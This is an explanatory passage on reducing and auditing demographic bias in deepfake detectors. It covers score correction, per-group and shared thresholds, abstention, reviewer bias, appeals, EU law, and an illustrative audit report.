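Ezeakunne and colleagues recommend using both stages, but in their results, separate thresholds for each group widened the gap again for three of the four detectors and helped only EfficientB4. Used alone, these thresholds cut Xception's false positives from 13.0% to 7.4%, but the rate of missed fakes, inferred from the published accuracy, rose from about 0.7% to 2.8%.

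### Correcting scores without group labels

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, correct a finished detector's scores without any group labels:

1. The existing detector scores the picture as usual, and nobody changes it.
2. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, turns the face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that places similar faces close together.
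3. A small network receives the embedding and the detector's score and produces a corrected score. It learns from images labelled only as real or fake.
4. One threshold applies to everyone's corrected scores.

If the detector tends to score a certain kind of face too high, the small network learns to lower the scores of faces in that neighbourhood. Brown and Russell compared this with two kinds of separate threshold. One used labels for 14 groups of gender and ethnicity, and the other used clusters of similar embeddings. They also counted how many of the 14 groups ended up at least as well served as before, which is a direct check for levelling down. These are the results for an Xception detector on OpenForensics, a collection of pictures that often show several people:

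| Correction | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Gap in false positives | Gap in fakes caught | Groups no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 92.9% | 5.3 | 15.4 | |
| Face embedding | 95.6% | 94.1% | 6.3 | 14.0 | 13 of 14 |
| Threshold per labelled group | 92.7% | 87.0% | 18.7 | 42.1 | 2 of 14 |
| Threshold per cluster | 94.1% | 92.6% | 6.3 | 13.0 | 0 of 14 |

The embedding method made the detector better for nearly everyone, including the worst-served group, but it hardly narrowed the gap. Separate thresholds for labelled groups were meant to raise the accuracy of the worst-served group, but they made 12 of the 14 groups worse off, probably because a threshold chosen on a few pictures of a small group fits those pictures but not new ones.

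Brown and Russell then left one forgery method, Face2Face, out of the detector's training and tested on it. The embedding correction raised Xception's accuracy from 41% to 64%, but the gap in the share of fakes caught grew from 24 points to 55. With a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, accuracy rose from 48% to 60% and the gap in false positives shrank from 65 points to 40. In both cases the AUC stayed below 0.6, so neither network detected fakes well enough for a smaller gap to mean much.

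### Objections to these methods

One objection to separate thresholds is that they may be illegal. To apply them, software has to guess each person's race or skin tone, and the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, including facial images, to sort individuals by race. The Act exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets. Its definition of such systems also excludes sorting that is ancillary to another service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, but it is unclear whether a threshold adjustment would qualify. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, which might cover an employer that screens video interviews for deepfakes.

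Most of the useful methods don't need to know a person's group when the detector makes a judgement. DAW-FDD, PG-FDD, FairReL and IIL use group labels only in training, where the exception for datasets is more likely to apply. In the FYC results, three of four detectors had a smaller gap with one shared threshold anyway. Brown and Russell's correction doesn't refer to any group, but they say it works because embeddings encode demographic information. A regulator could reasonably ask whether it indirectly treats people differently by race.

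The gains fade when forgers adopt new generators, as the tests on unfamiliar collections show. Auditors have to read such results with care, because a failing detector can look fair. In the Face2Face test with the smaller network, DAG-FDD had by far the smallest combined gap, 22 points, but its AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Developers can refit a small correction network on recent fakes much faster than they can retrain a detector, but this helps only if someone keeps collecting labelled fakes from new generators and measuring each group's errors on them.

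Label noise is the other serious difficulty, because nearly all the fairness methods above learned from labels that software predicted or that other teams had assigned to existing videos. If two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 2% and 10%, and a fifth of each group is mislabeled as the other, the measured rates are 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6% and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4%, so a true gap of 8 points is measured as 4.8. Likewise, a measured gap of 1.5 points could correspond to a true gap of 2.5. If labeling errors depend on lighting, as they do when software estimates skin tone from pixels, the measured gap could be too small or too large. A developer can still train on noisy labels, as long as the auditor tests the resulting detector on people whose labels were made carefully.

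Labels also leave people out. *FairForensics* (2026), which trains a detector with written descriptions of demographic groups, covers only groups defined in advance and does not address intersectional groups or continuous attributes such as skin tone. Methods without labels avoid this. Yoshii and colleagues infer stand-ins for groups from the detector's own features, and rebalance the training data by replacing a patch of one picture's coarse shading and colour with another picture's. They leave the fine detail, where traces of forgery tend to be, unchanged.

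### Setting one threshold for the worst-off group

An organisation that cannot change its detector can usually still choose the threshold. Suppose nine tenths of a platform's real uploads show group A and the rest show group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 0.8% of A's real pictures and 2.8% of B's, or 1.0% overall. That threshold is high enough if the platform aims for 1% overall. If it aims for at most 1% in every group, it has to raise the threshold until B's rate falls to 1.0% and A's to perhaps 0.2%. Only the test pictures need group labels, so the platform does not have to classify the people who upload pictures.

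With a stricter threshold, a detector misses more fakes. A platform can limit this by using the strict threshold only for removals and a lower one for sending pictures to a human reviewer. It also needs enough real pictures of the worst-off group to estimate that group's false-positive rate.

### Allowing "cannot tell"

A detector doesn't have to give a verdict on every picture. At a threshold of 0.5, the imaginary detector in the first worked example made 250 mistakes on 2,000 images. Suppose that it now answers "fake" above 0.8, "no sign of forgery" below 0.3 and "cannot tell" in between:

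| | "Fake" | "Cannot tell" | "No sign of forgery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real images | 10 | 140 | 850 |
| 1,000 fakes | 550 | 370 | 80 |

The mistakes fall from 250 to 90, but 510 pictures get no verdict. A user could also withhold a verdict on pictures that are too small, dark or compressed for the detector to judge reliably.

Letting a detector answer "cannot tell" can shift a gap between groups from errors to abstentions instead of closing it. If that answer makes a customer wait three days for a manual identity check, and 5% of one group and 20% of another receive it, the second group is still worse off. Auditors should therefore count these answers by group alongside the errors.

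### Requiring second evidence

Reviewers should treat a flag as a reason to investigate and should not decide a case on a single score. In the earlier example, where 1% of uploads are fake and a detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real pictures, only about 15% of the flagged pictures are fake. If an independent check with the same error rates also flags a picture, the chance that it is fake rises to 77%. This figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is probably not true of two detectors trained on the same collection of videos.

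Other kinds of evidence are more useful than a second detector. The uploader may have the original camera file, other frames taken seconds earlier, or a witness. Some cameras and editing programs attach Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits that follows the open C2PA standard. A valid record can help to show that a picture is genuine, but a missing one does not show that it is fake, because many devices never create the record and many apps remove it. A platform that treated a missing record as suspicious would penalise people with older or cheaper phones.

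### Biased reviewers

Many organisations have a person check doubtful pictures, but people also err unevenly. In *Diverse Misinformation*, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022) showed 2,016 American participants two ten-second clips each from a preview set of the DeepFake Detection Challenge. The participants thought they were judging communication styles, and learned only afterwards that some clips might be deepfakes. Their accuracy was 51%. The published counts imply that they identified about 28% of the fakes and about 27% of the genuine clips as fake.

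On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, white participants scored 0.05 on videos of people they saw as white and −0.05 on other videos. Participants of colour scored 0.09 on videos of people of colour, better than white participants did. The highest score was 0.15, from participants aged 18 to 29 judging videos of young people, on which older participants did worse. The study is good evidence that untrained viewers are close to guessing and slightly more accurate on people from their own group.

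*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* later found a different pattern, in which participants of all ethnicities tended to be better at spotting non-white synthetic faces. This was a side analysis, but it suggests that the quality of the fakes can matter more than the viewer's ethnicity. If generators make more convincing white faces, reviewers of any background will miss more of them.

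Matching reviewers to the race of the person pictured is thus not a sound remedy. An organisation can mix pictures whose origin it knows into the reviewers' queue and measure both kinds of error by group, as it would for a detector. Reviewers check the detector more independently if they record a judgement before seeing its score. Being alerted to fakes and having a machine's help both seem to matter. Lovato and colleagues cite an earlier study, based on the same source of videos, in which people who knew to look for deepfakes were right 66% of the time, and 73% after seeing a model's estimate.

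### Appeals

Some false flags will get through every safeguard, so the people affected need a way to contest them. A useful notice identifies the picture, states that an automated detector flagged it, and lists the evidence that could change the decision, such as the original file. A different person should then decide the appeal without treating the first verdict as proof, and the platform should correct any incorrect public label.

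Records of appeals also help auditors. If reviewers overturn 40% of the contested flags on one group's pictures and 10% on another's, the detector or the first review probably treats the first group worse. Similar rates would not establish equal treatment, because people who lack time, language skills or trust in the platform may not appeal. An auditor should therefore also recheck a random sample of uncontested flags.

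### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act regulates the people who make synthetic media. It sets no requirement for detectors to be accurate or to have equal error rates across groups. Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form, unless the tool only assists with standard editing, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. The marking duty should give watermark readers more marks to find, though the tools of people who ignore the law will still leave none.

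Other parts of the Act apply to some detectors. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, listed police systems for detecting deepfakes as high-risk. The final text dropped that entry but kept systems police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, which would probably include a detector used in an investigation. Providers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs on particular groups. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as race to find and correct bias. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and giving providers of existing generators more time to add their marks, so auditors should check which dates are in force.

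The EU's Digital Services Act helps people challenge a platform's wrongful removal of their pictures. Platforms must give reasons for a removal and say whether they used automated means. All but the smallest must also offer a free complaints process in which software alone cannot make the decision, and publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy. The largest must break these indicators down by official EU language, but not by skin tone or age. It is less clear that the right to complain covers pictures that are labelled "AI" but not removed. For identity checks, EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

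Standards don't set a rule for detectors either. ISO/IEC 19795-10 describes how to measure performance differences between demographic groups, but only for biometric systems such as face recognition. An auditor can borrow its approach but has to explain the rest of the method in the report.

### A model audit report

This imaginary report covers a detector that sends uploaded photographs to human reviewers.

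| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 2.1, at the supplier's threshold of 0.80 |
| Expected share of fakes | 1% of uploads |
| Real pictures | 7,500 adults, one photograph each, 2,500 per skin-tone band; half of each band in bright light, half in dim; same phones throughout |
| Fakes | 7,500, made from those photographs with five generators, two of them newer than the detector |
| Processing | Every picture resized and compressed as the platform does it |
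| Skin-tone labels | Median Monk shade from ten raters in five regions, who did not know which pictures were fake |
| Pictures without a verdict | None |

| Skin tone | Real pictures flagged (95% interval) | Fakes missed (95% interval) | Precision at 1% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 25 of 2,500, or 1.0% (0.7–1.5) | 450 of 2,500, or 18% (17–20) | 45% |
| Medium | 30 of 2,500, or 1.2% (0.8–1.7) | 475 of 2,500, or 19% (17–21) | 41% |
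| Dark | 55 of 2,500, or 2.2% (1.7–2.9) | 575 of 2,500, or 23% (21–25) | 26% |

The detector flags real pictures of dark-skinned people 2.2 times as often as those of light-skinned people, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (0.5 to 1.9). That is 1,200 more wrongly flagged pictures for every 100,000 real uploads from each group. The detector also misses more fakes of dark-skinned people, so a separate threshold for them would reduce one error and increase the other.

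The gap in false positives is 2.0 points (0.9 to 3.1) in dim light and 0.4 points (−0.4 to 1.2) in bright light, so dim light is the likely cause of most of it. The test is too small to rule out a modest gap in bright light.

We recommend raising the threshold to 0.88 for everyone. On a separate set of 7,500 real pictures, this lowered the false-positive rate for dark-skinned people to 1.0%. However, the detector then missed 31% of fakes depicting dark-skinned people. We also recommend using flags only to start a human review, answering "cannot tell" for very dark pictures, and reporting how often each group gets that answer.

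The test included no children, videos, screenshots or pictures forwarded through messaging apps. The results apply only to version 2.1 of the detector. The audit should be repeated after any update and when a major new generator appears.

The platform paid for the audit. The supplier saw the results two weeks before publication, and its reply is attached. Other auditors can obtain the pictures, labels and scores on request.
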